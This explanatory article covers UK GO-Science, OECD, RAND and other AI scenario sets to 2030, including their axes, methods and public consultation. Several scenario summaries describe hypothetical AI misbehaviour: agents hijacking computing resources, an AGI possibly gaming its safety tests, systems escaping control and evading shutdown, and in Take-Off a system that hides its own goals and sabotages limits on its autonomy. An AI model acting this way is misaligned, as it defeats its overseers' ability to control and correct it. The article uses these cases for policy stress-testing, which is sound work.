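# Government and think-tank scenarios for frontier AI

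## What an AI scenario set is and who produces them

An AI scenario set is a small group of contrasting stories about how artificial intelligence could develop, most often up to 2030. Officials ask how a plan would fare in each story and rework the parts that fail, an exercise that foresight teams call stress-testing. Since 2023, governments, international organisations and policy institutes have published several such sets, and the United Kingdom has already rewritten its own.

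A scenario describes a possible future without predicting it or estimating its probability, as a forecast would. Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, cite a typical forecast, a survey in which AI researchers gave even odds that machines would automate all human tasks by 2047. Scenario writers want stories that are internally consistent and different enough from one another to expose weaknesses in different plans. They write several because a reader with a single timeline cannot tell whether a plan that works there would work anywhere else. Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* (2021) follows one detailed timeline, and the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, drew on it for its own set of scenarios.

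Governments have turned to scenarios mainly because experts disagree so widely about the odds of different outcomes. For the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI* (2023), the Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which supports the government's chief scientific adviser, asked specialists when AI might match people across most mental tasks. Their answers ranged from 2025 to 2070 to never, which is too wide a spread for a department to plan around the average. The people best placed to narrow the range work for the companies that build the models, and the UK government cautioned that many of those who expect the milestone soon have a commercial interest in it. Quantitative forecasts can also leave out what happens when people combine several AI systems, or whether the public will accept those systems.

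Scenarios are useful because a government has to decide on power supply and school curricula before measurements of AI progress come in. This is a better argument for them than the one in GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the revised British set, which claims that data and probabilities can settle a risk but not this kind of uncertainty. That claim is too strong. In 2023, AutoGPT, an early attempt at a program that pursues a goal by itself, frequently got stuck in a loop, and nobody knew how soon such agents would do useful work. Measurements have since answered a good part of that question.

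### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In 2023 the term covered OpenAI's GPT-4, while a scenario about frontier AI in 2030 concerns models that nobody has built yet.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed meaning, and a system could meet the loosest definition years before the strictest. GO-Science uses the term for human-level or better performance across most cognitive tasks. Pavel and colleagues use a much stricter definition, under which AGI must be able to perform any intellectual task that a person can. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington security think tank CNAS, requires only human-level performance on "a wide variety of tasks".

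RAND, the American research organisation, has run exercises in which participants advise a US government confronted with AGI. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* that the advice depended on how much time participants thought they had, and that this depended on what each of them took AGI to be. GO-Science tells policymakers not to fixate on the AGI threshold, since AI could transform society well before anyone agrees that a system has crossed it.

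An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify, because its trained parameters (the numbers that hold what it has learned) are public. A closed-weight model stays under its developer's control, and outsiders use it through an interface that the developer can restrict or shut down. Many scenario sets draw this distinction because a government can press a company to withdraw a closed model, but nobody can recall an open one.

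A critical uncertainty is a factor that strongly affects the future of AI and that nobody can yet predict. Scenario writers turn each one into an axis, a scale between two extreme but believable outcomes. GO-Science scores its axes from 1 to 5.

Two axes are enough to show the idea. In the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, one variable is pace, either gradual or fast, and the other is control, either scattered among competing developers or concentrated in one. Crossing them gives four worlds. Suppose a ministry wants to license the developers of the most powerful models:

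| | Many competing developers | One dominant developer |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual progress | Many suppliers sell useful but narrow tools. The ministry has time to write its rule and too many developers to license. | One firm sells most of the tools. A single licence covers the market, and the firm has years to lobby over the terms. |
| Fast progress | Rivals race towards general-purpose agents. New models arrive faster than the ministry can assess them. | One company or state holds the strongest system. The ministry may need the developer more than the developer needs a licence. |

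The plan runs into a different problem in each box, which a ministry that expected only one future would probably have missed. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), the first British set, contains a real example. If highly capable open models spread, effective laws may need to cover anyone who develops or uses them, not only the original creators.

Each additional axis doubles the number of combinations. The five axes that GO-Science used in 2023 give 32 combinations, and the nine yes-or-no questions behind the Centre for Future Generations scenarios give 512, so much of the work is eliminating combinations. In this process, usually called morphological analysis, the writers list every combination and remove those that contradict themselves.

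GO-Science wrote its scenarios "policy off", as though the UK government took no new action. Officials can then add a policy and see what difference it makes. This assumption also makes the scenarios somewhat pessimistic, because the government doesn't respond when things go wrong.

The time horizon of an AI model also recurs in these scenarios. It is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR, a research group that tests AI models, mainly uses a 50 percent rate. According to METR figures quoted by GO-Science, the horizon of frontier models in software engineering rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. A 12-hour horizon means that the model succeeds about half the time at tasks that would take a skilled person 12 hours, not that the model runs for that long.

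### Who writes the sets

The most official scenario sets come from central government science offices, and GO-Science is the main example. It produced its first set to prepare for the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023, with contributions from over 70 experts from universities, industry and government. It revised the set with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the AI Security Institute, the state body that tests advanced models. Thirteen departments and agencies, including the Treasury and the Ministry of Defence, took part in the workshops. GO-Science wants the result to serve as a shared baseline, so that departments do not each plan for a different version of 2030.

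Among international bodies, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, has the most detailed set. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) is a working paper, so it does not represent the member governments' views. Delegations from nine countries commented on it, including Brazil, India and Saudi Arabia, which are not OECD members. This mixed readership may help to explain why the paper covers what AI will be able to do but not the politics. The Centre for Future Generations is independent of any government but writes with European policymakers in mind. Its *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) sets out five scenarios that range from a plateau in capability to a runaway acceleration.

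Security institutes ask more narrowly who gains power. RAND funded the study by Pavel and colleagues from gifts and its own operating income, so no ministry ordered it. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* uses games as well as research to prepare decision-makers for the national security consequences of AGI. Think tanks and officials sometimes work on scenarios together, as the Centre for International Governance Innovation did in Canada with the Privy Council Office, the department that serves the prime minister and cabinet. Their workshop report, *AI National Security Scenarios*, urges governments to prepare for a full range of futures, including AGI or even superintelligence within five years.

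Smaller governments tend to rely on foresight units, teams dedicated to studying possible futures. One such unit, Policy Horizons Canada, published *Foresight on AI* (2026), which has four scenarios. Some of its scenes take place in 2035, five years after the date used in the British and OECD scenarios.

These producers read one another's work. The Centre for Future Generations took the publication of the first British set as support for its own choice of method. GO-Science thanks Hamish Hobbs, who drafted the OECD paper, among the outside experts who helped with GO-Science's revision. The fastest scenarios in the OECD paper and the GO-Science revision both include, word for word, the statement that "AI-guided robots can handle complex tasks in dynamic real-world environments". Agreement between two sets about 2030 is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent judgements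 would be.

### The main sets and their dates

| Set | Scenarios | Age of the evidence | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| GO-Science, first set | 5 | Research from April to September 2023 | 28 April 2025, with January 2024 on the report itself |
| Pavel and colleagues, RAND | 8 | Sources from as late as April 2025 | July 2025 |
| Özcan and colleagues, Centre for Future Generations | 5, each with two endings | Work from August 2024 to April 2025 | July 2025 |
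| Hobbs and colleagues, OECD | 4, with eight variants | Information up to October 2025, capability scores from late 2024 | February 2026 |
| Policy Horizons Canada | 4 | Earlier insights, the first ten from February 2025 | February 2026 |
| GO-Science, revision | 5 | Data up to at least February 2026 | 15 June 2026 |

The first British set took by far the longest to be published in full. Short versions of all five scenarios came out in October 2023, when the UK government promised the full report "shortly". The report is an annex to DSIT's discussion paper *Frontier AI* (2023), whose update log dates its release to 28 April 2025, nineteen months after the research ended. Until then, outsiders lacked the full method, much of the evidence and the results of a consultation with the public. The evidence was dated by the time it appeared. The report described Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2 as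 current products, although three months earlier the Chinese firm DeepSeek had released a system that it trained at a fraction of its Western rivals' costs.

A delay matters more when models change faster, and the revised British report contains evidence for two different rates of change. In its evidence annex, GO-Science repeats an estimate that time horizons double about every seven months. At that rate, a horizon of 4 minutes in March 2024 would have grown to roughly 40 minutes by February 2026. METR instead measured 12 hours, which implies a doubling about every three months. At the faster rate, horizons double more than once in the four months between the revision's latest data and its publication, and about six times in nineteen months. The measure covers software tasks at partial reliability, so it doesn't show how fast AI in general is changing, but it is enough to make the age of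 the evidence one of the first things to check in any scenario set.

Outdated capability data weakens the slowest scenario most. Hobbs and colleagues begin with a future in which progress stalls at roughly today's level, but their capability scores describe late 2024, more than a year before publication. Any gains the models made in between had already made that scenario less accurate before anyone used it. This problem affects the RAND set less, because Pavel and colleagues take AGI as given and ask what follows.

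Scenario writers know that their work can go out of date quickly. GO-Science warned in its first report that parts of it might soon be out of date, and its revision describes outcomes in 2030 rather than the abilities of particular models. The Centre for Future Generations kept revising its drafts as news came in, then set a cutoff of April 2025.

### Five ways to build a set

The sets differ in method as well as age. GO-Science chooses a handful of uncertain factors, gives each an axis and looks for combinations that make sense together. Özcan and colleagues use much the same method. The OECD team instead scores AI on nine abilities, such as language and physical manipulation, and asks how far each could advance by 2030.

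RAND varies strategic assumptions, chiefly whether one actor or several develop AGI and whether the United States, its rivals or neither come out stronger. This approach borrows from assumption-based planning, a RAND method for finding the beliefs a plan rests on and asking what happens if they fail. RAND's exercises stage a crisis in which participants must recommend a response while the facts are still in dispute. Policy Horizons Canada writes scenes from daily life, such as a school dashboard that alerts a mother to her son's third bathroom break of the day.

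## How the UK built its first five scenarios in 2023

GO-Science began the research for its first AI scenarios in April 2023 and had to finish in time for the AI Safety Summit that November. It combined expert workshops, of the kind its manual for policy teams recommends, with morphological analysis. The manual's usual exercise, described in *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), ends with four scenarios, the number that two crossed axes produce. The future of AI seemed to depend on more than two factors, and morphological analysis can handle many at once. GO-Science added the method to the manual in June 2023, midway through the AI research, according to *The new Futures Toolkit is here!* (2023).

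### Choosing the five axes

GO-Science used desk research and workshops to draw up a list of 27 uncertainties, such as whether AI would come to understand the physical world and how far countries would bring chip production home. The team grouped these into five critical uncertainties and described the two ends of an axis for each.

| Critical uncertainty | Low end in 2030 | High end in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
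| Capability | AI improves gradually, answers requests under human oversight and does not improve itself. | An early AGI acts without human input, even in the physical world, sets its own goals and improves itself. |
| Ownership, access and constraints | Big technology firms own most models and control access. Chips and data are scarce. | Start-ups and open-source developers run cheaper models themselves. Chips and data are plentiful. |
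| Safety | Safety work lags behind AI development, and critical systems rely on AI anyway. | Safety work keeps pace, and critical systems use AI only where people have good reason to trust it. |
| Level and distribution of use | AI plays a small part in daily life, businesses hide their use of it, and the public dislikes it. | AI plays a large part in daily life, businesses disclose their use of it, and the public likes it. |
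| Geopolitical context | Countries withhold resources and their rules diverge. Conflict disrupts supply chains. | Countries share resources and align their rules. Conflict is less common. |

GO-Science called these extremes "an unrealistically binary simplification" and planned to restore the detail when it drafted the stories. The bigger problem is that each extreme combines traits that don't always occur together. One, for example, combines open access with small developers and cheap models. But in 2023 the most capable open models came from large technology companies, as GO-Science noted, so a model like Meta's Llama 2 fit neither extreme.

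The axis for use has the same fault, because it combines how much people use AI with how they feel about it. A world where companies adopt AI eagerly but the public resents it is hard to place on that scale. One of the final scenarios describes such a world, with high adoption among both large firms and start-ups, and it scores a middling 3. When GO-Science revised the scenarios in 2026, it gave job losses a separate axis.

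### Cutting 32 combinations to 13

GO-Science narrowed down the 2⁵ = 32 possible worlds by comparing the extremes of its five axes in pairs, asking, for instance, whether open access could coexist with close international cooperation. Five axes make ten pairs, each with four combinations of extremes, so there are 40 comparisons to make.

That is more comparisons than there are worlds, but each comparison can rule out several worlds at once. If two extremes can't coexist, every world containing both is ruled out. The other three axes can still vary, so each rejected pair removes 2³ = 8 of the 32 worlds, although different pairs may remove some of the same worlds. Four suitably chosen pairs would be enough to leave exactly 13, the number that survived.

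GO-Science did not publish a list of the 19 worlds it removed, but it did publish its experts' views on how the uncertainties interact, in enough detail to rule out a world by hand. Suppose that AI in 2030 is highly capable, open to everyone and unsafe, yet people use it for everything and governments cooperate closely on it. The experts thought people and businesses were unlikely to trust systems with safety concerns, so the heavy use is hard to explain. They also expected open systems to suffer more misuse, which would turn the public against AI, and thought big firms were better at getting a technology into mass use. The close cooperation is also hard to explain, because the experts considered it difficult when nobody controls access and thought highly capable systems could set off an arms race.

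Six of the ten pairs in this world conflict with the experts' account. Only three fit it well: safety rules tend to lag behind capable systems, open systems are easier to misuse, and cooperation encourages use. A writer could invent a special reason for one or two of the conflicts, but a story that needed six would be no use for testing a policy.

A scenario could be kept even if it combined features that the experts thought fit poorly together. They thought high capability fit best with controlled access, because only big firms could afford the computing power and data. One of the final five scenarios nonetheless combines high capability with open access, and relies on a chip shortage to explain how that happened. Another, AI Disappoints, has weak AI controlled by a few firms, although the experts had expected weak AI to go with open access, since outsiders can catch up when the leaders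 stall. They had also expected weak AI to be less safe, because many small systems are hard to regulate, but the scenario scores 4 out of 5 for safety. According to its text, open-source developers have room to catch up, which is hard to reconcile with the lowest possible score for open access.

According to the glossary in the same report, axes should be independent of one another. These five clearly were not, because the comparison of pairs led to removals.

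### The vote and the drafting

Experts then voted on the 13 remaining worlds. GO-Science wanted a final five that were "sufficiently diverse and interesting", not necessarily the five most likely. This step is the hardest to check because the office published neither the votes nor the eight rejected worlds. It named 29 outside experts who joined the workshops or gave advice. Six of them worked at Google DeepMind, including its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, so a company with a commercial interest in how people imagine AI contributed to the process. The 29 also included Dexter Docherty of the OECD, who later helped write its scenarios.

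When drafting the scenarios, the team replaced the two extremes on each axis with a score from 1 to 5. It then wrote a story for each scenario, with turning points in 2025, the economic and social background of 2030 and a list of questions for policymakers. It also illustrated the scenarios with estimates of how widely different groups would use AI. These estimates are not evidence for the scenarios, because the team derived them from the stories and not from any quantitative study.

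GO-Science assumed in every scenario that frontier models would keep improving for a few years, that a few companies would stay at or near the front, and that existing harms such as disinformation would get worse. It kept more radical possibilities separate from the axes as "wildcards", which it considered possible but unlikely by 2030. They include superintelligence and a security breach that releases a leading company's models to the public. Officials can add a wildcard to any scenario to test whether a plan would still work.

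The UK government built the scenarios quickly. It thanked more than 50 experts for their help, "often with unreasonable deadlines". GO-Science warned that it may have missed some evidence or perspectives because of the speed, and that the scenarios, as published, might not suit every question about AI policy.

### The five scenarios

In this table, a high score for access means open access, and a low one means that a few companies control the models.

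| Axis | Unpredictable Advanced AI | AI Disrupts the Workforce | AI "Wild West" | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | AI Disappoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Access | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Safety | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Use | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Cooperation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

**Unpredictable Advanced AI** starts with a conflict that disrupts the supply of advanced chips in 2025. Only the big laboratories can afford the remaining chips, so open-source developers concentrate on systems that need less computing power. In the late 2020s they connect several narrow systems into agents that can plan long tasks and teach themselves to use new software. Some agents pirate software or hijack computing resources to reach their goals. The big laboratories lag by only a few weeks, but that is long enough for attackers to do serious damage, and the attackers keep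 the tools afterwards. By 2030 intelligence services know of terrorist groups using these tools to develop bioweapons. Academics use the same tools to develop vaccines and new materials for storing energy.

In **AI Disrupts the Workforce**, nobody builds a general-purpose system of that kind. Data centres and good training data are scarce, so companies build narrower systems that do particular jobs very well. Robots and self-driving vehicles also improve. Inflation keeps wages high compared with the cost of AI, so firms replace staff, especially in IT, accounting and transport. The scenario scores 5 for safety because the systems do what their operators expect, but people still protest because they have lost jobs and income. This is probably the most useful scenario in the set for a government whose AI policy consists mainly of testing models, because every model in it could pass the tests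 and the job losses would still happen.

**AI "Wild West"** has weaker systems and far more suppliers, including authoritarian states whose cheap, capable products sell in Britain. Criminals clone voices and faces for fraud, and buy add-ons to open models for phishing and identity theft. No single system is especially dangerous, and the mainstream companies have reasonably good safeguards, but the police and regulators struggle with the volume of misuse. New digital industries partly make up for job losses in fields such as computer programming.

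The most ambitious scenario is **Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge**. A large company launches a service that it calls AGI, and the evidence seems to support the claim. The system can work on one task for days or weeks with little or no supervision. AI has already helped to solve big health problems, and some employers have shortened the working week. The new system has passed all the agreed safety checks, but the evaluators do not know whether it behaves well or has recognised that it is being tested. So many people and businesses depend on AI that pausing it would be very difficult. GO-Science saw both the greatest benefits and the greatest chance of catastrophe in this scenario. Some of its experts thought such outcomes implausible by 2030, while others thought them plausible enough to plan for.

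In **AI Disappoints**, accuracy problems delay several prominent products in 2025, investors pull out, and a brief financial crisis follows. Money moves to fusion energy and quantum computing. AI still makes mistakes where facts matter and needs close supervision, so most jobs stay as they are. Companies stop describing their products as AI because the label puts customers off, which makes the products harder to regulate. A government that lets its AI skills and infrastructure run down during the slump might regret it if progress resumes in the 2030s.

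### Gaps in the scores

Cooperation never scores higher than 3, and it reaches 3 only where AI is weakest. Knife's Edge scores 2, even though it has controlled access, fairly good safety and very high use, all of which the experts had linked to closer cooperation. In the story, the reasons are disagreement over how to keep the new system safe and the power of the big technology companies. A version with more cooperation would also have been believable.

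GO-Science recommends stronger international collaboration as a "low regret" step in all five scenarios. Officials can use the scenarios to see what happens without that collaboration, but not what would happen if governments achieved it, including what might go wrong. For example, every country might adopt the same mistaken safety standard.

Access and safety are also tied together. Both scenarios with open access score 1 or 2 for safety, and all three with controlled access score 4 or 5, so the set has no world with safe open models or unsafe closed ones. Yet the UK government had warned that if everyone relied on a few closed models, a safety failure or an undetected bias could spread across the whole system. It had also noted that outside developers can find faults in open models. Testing a ban on powerful open models against only these five scenarios will therefore make the ban look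 better than it should, though it might still be right.

Knife's Edge scores 4 for safety, although it is the scenario most likely to end in catastrophe. The score seems to reflect how well safety measures have worked so far, and is a poor guide to how much damage a failure would do. The Wild West scores low mostly because criminals misuse AI, even though the team had classed misuse under "use" rather than "safety". Someone who reads only the table could easily conclude that the Wild West is the more dangerous world.

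### Why the set has no favourable future

GO-Science "deliberately avoided including any scenarios that are largely benign or favourable". The scenarios leave out new action by the UK government, and most of the experts believed that governments would have to act to deal with the risks. GO-Science therefore reasoned that these futures should have serious problems.

This doesn't follow, because the experts thought that action was needed to *ensure* that the risks were dealt with. Government action may be needed to make a good outcome dependable, but one could also come about by luck, or because companies and other countries handled things well. GO-Science accepted that a more positive future was not implausible. It chose scenarios that were plausible and varied, so one in which things went well by luck should have qualified.

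The rule about government action covers only the UK, so it doesn't require the exclusion either. Many of the experts wanted international action as well, and the high end of the cooperation axis already describes countries aligning their rules. A scenario could have included that alignment while Britain did nothing new. GO-Science did something close to this in 2026, when it kept the rule but included a scenario with an economic boom, mostly secure systems and international standards.

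A better argument for the exclusion is that the scenarios were meant to test policies under difficult conditions. With little time and room for only five scenarios, officials would have learned less from a world where most plans succeed than from another difficult one. I would accept that argument for testing whether a safety policy is strong enough, but it fails for testing whether one is too strong. A rule that slows automation looks sensible in AI Disrupts the Workforce, but officials also need to know what benefits it would sacrifice if automation were going well. Knife's Edge comes closest to showing this, with higher productivity and few net job losses, but the threat of catastrophe dominates that scenario.

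Each of the five scenarios comes with a list of opportunities, so none is one-sided, and GO-Science tells policy teams to avoid "overly utopian or dystopian perspectives". The report also describes a separate positive future, with better public services, faster drug design and more free time. That description has no scores, turning points or estimates of AI use, so officials can adopt it as a goal but can't test policies against it as they can with the five scenarios.

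### What the public thought

GO-Science, with support from the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, hired the research company Thinks to discuss the scenarios with members of the public. Thinks recruited 32 people in three locations, with varied backgrounds and opinions about AI. Each attended two workshops, the first in person and the second online.

In the first workshop, participants talked about what they already knew and then weighed up four factors: safety, capability, use and constraints. Constraints replaced ownership and access so that people could talk about laws and regulation. There was no factor for international cooperation. Participants then discussed the risks, opportunities and plausibility of each of the five scenarios before returning to the four factors. In the second workshop, they decided which risks and opportunities mattered most and who should act on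 them.

Participants agreed that AI should be useful but never at the expense of safety, and they saw constraints as a way to achieve safety. Thinks had defined a safer system as one that is more reliable, better understood and appropriately used, which few people would be likely to oppose. It is more revealing that participants were comfortable with less capable AI if it was safer, although they did not want AI so weak that it brought no real benefit.

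Their reactions to the scenarios differed more:

- **Unpredictable Advanced AI** struck them as frightening and largely plausible, and some felt that it was already starting to happen. Fear of terrorism and accidents outweighed the hope of better medicine.
- **AI Disrupts the Workforce** seemed inevitable to most, though a few put the disruption down to teething problems. Participants wondered how an economy could grow if "a nation of unemployed people" had no money to spend.
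- **AI "Wild West"** seemed somewhat plausible if the government regulated badly. It left people feeling powerless, and they worried most about fraud.
- **Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge** divided them on plausibility. They thought that the benefits could be large but found them hard to picture, and some were openly afraid.
- **AI Disappoints** was their favourite, because "society is still here, and jobs are still here". They disagreed about whether it would happen. Some remembered earlier hypes that had come to nothing, while others expected society to keep pushing for the next big thing.

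Participants held the government and regulators responsible for safe AI and for protecting jobs. They wanted the state to stop companies from making staff redundant because of AI, and to use taxes to pay for retraining. They expected businesses to follow the rules and be open with the public, but did not think businesses would behave responsibly without government pressure.

Thirty-two people can't represent the country, and GO-Science acknowledged that the exercise was smaller and faster than it would have liked. The experts it consulted wanted a much larger public dialogue before anyone used such findings to design regulation. The choice of scenarios probably affected the answers as well. Participants found risks easier to imagine than benefits, and GO-Science thought this was partly because the scenarios concentrated on risks. That can't be the whole explanation, since people had voiced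 more worry than excitement before they saw the scenarios. But participants' preference for AI Disappoints, in which little had changed, is weak evidence that the public wants slower progress, because the other four scenarios all had serious new dangers. Thinks never asked participants to compare AI Disappoints with a world in which powerful AI had turned out well.

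## What the UK changed in its 2026 scenarios

When GO-Science revised the 2023 scenarios in June 2026, it added the first in which powerful AI turns out well. It also thoroughly rewrote the others. Even the slowest scenario now has AI writing nearly all software code by 2030, and the new set pays far more attention to jobs.

### Six axes instead of five

GO-Science concluded that its critical uncertainties still covered the main questions about AI, but it rewrote all the evidence behind them and changed some of the axes after comments from peer reviewers. The most important change is a separate axis for labour displacement. In 2023, a single axis covered both how much people used AI and how that affected their jobs. With two axes, a scenario can have AI in use almost everywhere while most people keep their jobs.

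The 2026 scenarios move shortages of chips and data from the ownership and access axis to capability, because shortages mainly affect how fast AI improves. The open end of the ownership and access axis had assumed plentiful supplies, so the change makes it easier to describe a world with both scarce chips and open competition.

The safety axis is now called security and includes misuse by criminals and hostile states, which was previously part of the use axis. This fixes the mismatch in the Wild West scenario's old safety score, but a single score now covers both AI that escapes its operators' control and AI that follows a criminal's instructions, which need different remedies.

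| Axis | A score of 1 in 2030 | A score of 5 in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Shortages slow progress. AI automates many digital tasks but struggles with long, open-ended ones. | Progress accelerates. AI outperforms experts in nearly all mental abilities and learns from its mistakes. |
| Distribution and model access | A few companies and countries control the frontier. Open models are far behind, and the public has limited access to the best systems. | Many companies and countries compete at the frontier. Open models are about as good as closed ones, and everyone can afford the best. |
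| Security | AI often evades control. Malfunctions and misuse are severe and widespread. | AI stays under control and does what its operators intend. Some misuse continues. |
| Adoption | People use AI regularly, but mainly for certain tasks and with tight limits on its autonomy. | AI is part of daily life and of most businesses, and people give it wide autonomy. |
| Labour displacement | AI mostly helps workers and creates many new roles. | AI mostly replaces workers and creates fewer new roles. |
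| Global cooperation | Rivalry leads to conflict and disrupts supply chains. | Countries still compete, including militarily, but agree on shared standards for AI. |

These scores are relative to 2026. Even a capability score of 1 means AI that is substantially better than anything available when GO-Science wrote the report, and even an adoption score of 1 means widespread use. A scenario can therefore score lower than it did in the 2023 set even though its AI is much more powerful. The top cooperation score also requires less cooperation than before. In 2023 a score of 5 meant shared resources and less conflict, but a world with continuing military competition over AI can now score 5.

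### Which steps GO-Science repeated

GO-Science says the new scenarios use the same methodology as the old ones, but its detailed account only partly supports this. The team reviewed the uncertainties, redefined the extremes of the axes, wrote new narratives and tested them in expert workshops and peer review. GO-Science describes the elimination of implausible combinations and the experts' vote only as steps taken in 2023. Repeating the elimination with six axes would have meant starting from 2⁶ = 64 combinations and making 60 comparisons between extremes. The team appears to have worked from the existing five scenarios instead, since four of the new ones have a direct predecessor.

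The methodology chapter opens with a long description of the 2023 procedure, so readers can easily miss what changed in 2026. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) presented the five old uncertainties as the foundation of the new set. Reusing the old scenarios saved time and gave continuity to departments that already worked with them, but most of the set still reflects a vote experts took when AI agents barely worked.

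The advisers changed more than the method. One of the 16 outside experts GO-Science thanks is from Google DeepMind, compared with six of 29 for the first set. The 16 include the economists Anton Korinek and Diane Coyle, a sensible choice for a revision so concerned with jobs. The report describes no new workshops with the public, which is a pity because participants could now have compared a future of slow AI progress with one in which powerful AI had gone fairly well.

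### Three capability trajectories

GO-Science sorts the five scenarios by how fast AI improves. Progress slows in two of them, continues in two and accelerates sharply in one.

If progress slows, AI in 2030 outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks. In fields such as programming, where a computer can check answers, it beats experts and completes tasks that would take an experienced person days. Elsewhere it works about as well as a competent assistant given clear instructions. It still has trouble with original ideas, open-ended work and remembering what it learns on the job. Robots do precise, repetitive work in factories.

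If progress continues, AI matches the average person at most cognitive tasks and can do most of what a remote worker does. It completes projects that would take an experienced person a month or longer, and it maintains working relationships by email. AI also does a large share of AI research, but the returns diminish because computing power and good data run short.

In the take-off trajectory, AI automates AI research, and each improvement speeds up the next. The leading systems outperform experts at almost all cognitive tasks, learn continuously and can pursue a goal for any length of time.

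The task lengths look cautious compared with the evidence in the same report. If METR's 12-hour figure from February 2026 doubled every seven months, the slower of the report's two rates, it would reach about 160 hours, or one working month, in spring 2028. However, this comparison overstates AI's progress because the trajectory requires dependable work of many kinds, not only software.

Timing is a bigger weakness, because every turning point that GO-Science dates falls in 2028 or later. In both slow scenarios, progress continues until 2028 and then falters. In the faster scenarios, the most disruptive changes begin in 2029. A policy that takes eighteen months to set up would therefore be ready in time in all five scenarios. Officials should also ask what would happen if the events of 2029 came in 2027, or if progress stalled immediately.

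### The five scenarios

| Axis | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Distribution and model access | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Security | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Adoption | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Labour displacement | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Global cooperation | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The best feature of the new set is its pairs of scenarios with equally capable AI. Slow Burn is paired with Open Frontier, and Augmented Growth with Transformation Economy. Officials can compare the two scenarios in each pair to see how much the outcomes depend on things other than the technology.

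In Slow Burn, the market for AI investments falls in 2028. Many start-ups collapse, the big technology companies survive, and British growth weakens without a recession. Developers concentrate on turning existing models into products and compete on price. Employers hold back on using AI because of legal liability, unreliable systems and public opposition, which populist parties encourage. Attackers use AI heavily, but defenders mostly keep up because AI also finds and fixes flaws in software. Few people lose their jobs, although many office workers spend the day managing several AI agents. The displacement score of 1 is slightly misleading, because the low end of that axis includes many new roles and Slow Burn creates only a few.

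Open Frontier is far more turbulent. Conflict in East Asia restricts the supply of chips, so businesses choose open-weight models that need less computing power, and Chinese systems become standard outside the United States and Europe. Start-ups use cheap models to challenge established firms. Technology, finance and professional services firms lay off junior staff and some middle managers. Criminals and hostile states automate weeks-long cyberattacks, and occasionally an AI system escapes its operators' control, gathers resources and evades shutdown. This scenario is a good starting point for a department that assumes slow progress means low risk.

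Augmented Growth is the new, more hopeful scenario. AI could do most remote work, but laws, social expectations and scarce computing power keep people involved in most tasks. Firms mainly use AI to produce more, unemployment stays stable, and real wages grow as fast as they did in the 2000s. Dangerous incidents earlier in the decade have pushed developers to make their systems safer and allied governments to agree on standards, though nobody can confirm that every country complies. Some workers lose skills and struggle when the AI fails. GO-Science warns that people may not keep these jobs in the long term.

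In Augmented Growth, the shortage of computing power helps to protect jobs because it limits how much work companies can automate and gives the labour market time to adjust. A ministry that tested a plan for more data centres against this scenario might find that the plan raised output but also removed one of the things keeping people in work. The scores don't show this effect, because shortages now count towards capability. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy both score 3 for capability, although computing power is cheaper and more plentiful in Transformation Economy.

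GO-Science also compares the speed of adoption with earlier technologies:

- In Slow Burn, AI spreads about as fast as electricity did in the early twentieth century, and only a small proportion of firms have integrated it by 2030.
- In Open Frontier, it spreads like the internet in the early 2000s, to a sizeable minority of firms.
- In Augmented Growth, it spreads like smartphones in the 2010s, to about half of businesses.
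- Transformation Economy and Take-Off have no precedent, and most businesses use AI in both.

### Why job losses slow growth in one scenario and not in another

The Transformation Economy and Take-Off scenarios begin the same way. From 2029, firms automate many of the jobs that people can do remotely. Entry-level hiring collapses in many sectors, and only half of those who lose their jobs find new ones, often at lower pay.

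In the Transformation Economy scenario, two American companies supply most of the AI. Their models match an average person and generally do what their operators intend. Open-weight models are about 18 months behind. Britain's main political problem is its dependence on foreign technology, which gives it little leverage in trade negotiations.

In Take-Off, the leading American companies have formed a partnership with the US government that controls the strongest systems. Britain, as a member of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, gets limited access several months after the US government, and the public waits even longer. China has nationalised its AI industry and is close behind. In the rush, American developers dismiss signs that the leading system acquired its own goals during training. The system already controls critical infrastructure, and it hides its aims and sabotages work that could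 limit its autonomy.

Both scenarios score 1 for cooperation, which makes them look more alike than they are. Only Take-Off has an arms race, which GO-Science compares to the Cold War. The problem in the other scenario is British dependence on American suppliers.

In Transformation Economy, unemployment reaches the level of a recession and growth suffers. In Take-Off, unemployment is higher still, but the economy grows as fast as it did in the boom after the Second World War. GO-Science attributes the difference in growth to what happens to the money that employers no longer pay in wages.

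Suppose a British firm replaces staff who cost £10 million a year with AI that costs £4 million (illustrative figures). The former staff cut their spending by £7 million. The £4 million goes to a supplier abroad. The firm's owners gain £6 million but spend or invest only £3 million of it in Britain. Demand for British goods and services therefore falls by £4 million, so other firms sell less and may cut jobs or wages.

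This happens across the country in the Transformation Economy scenario. High energy prices and planning restrictions also leave Britain short of data centres, so firms rent computing power from elsewhere in Europe and even more money leaves the country. The government collects less tax on wages and pays out more in welfare.

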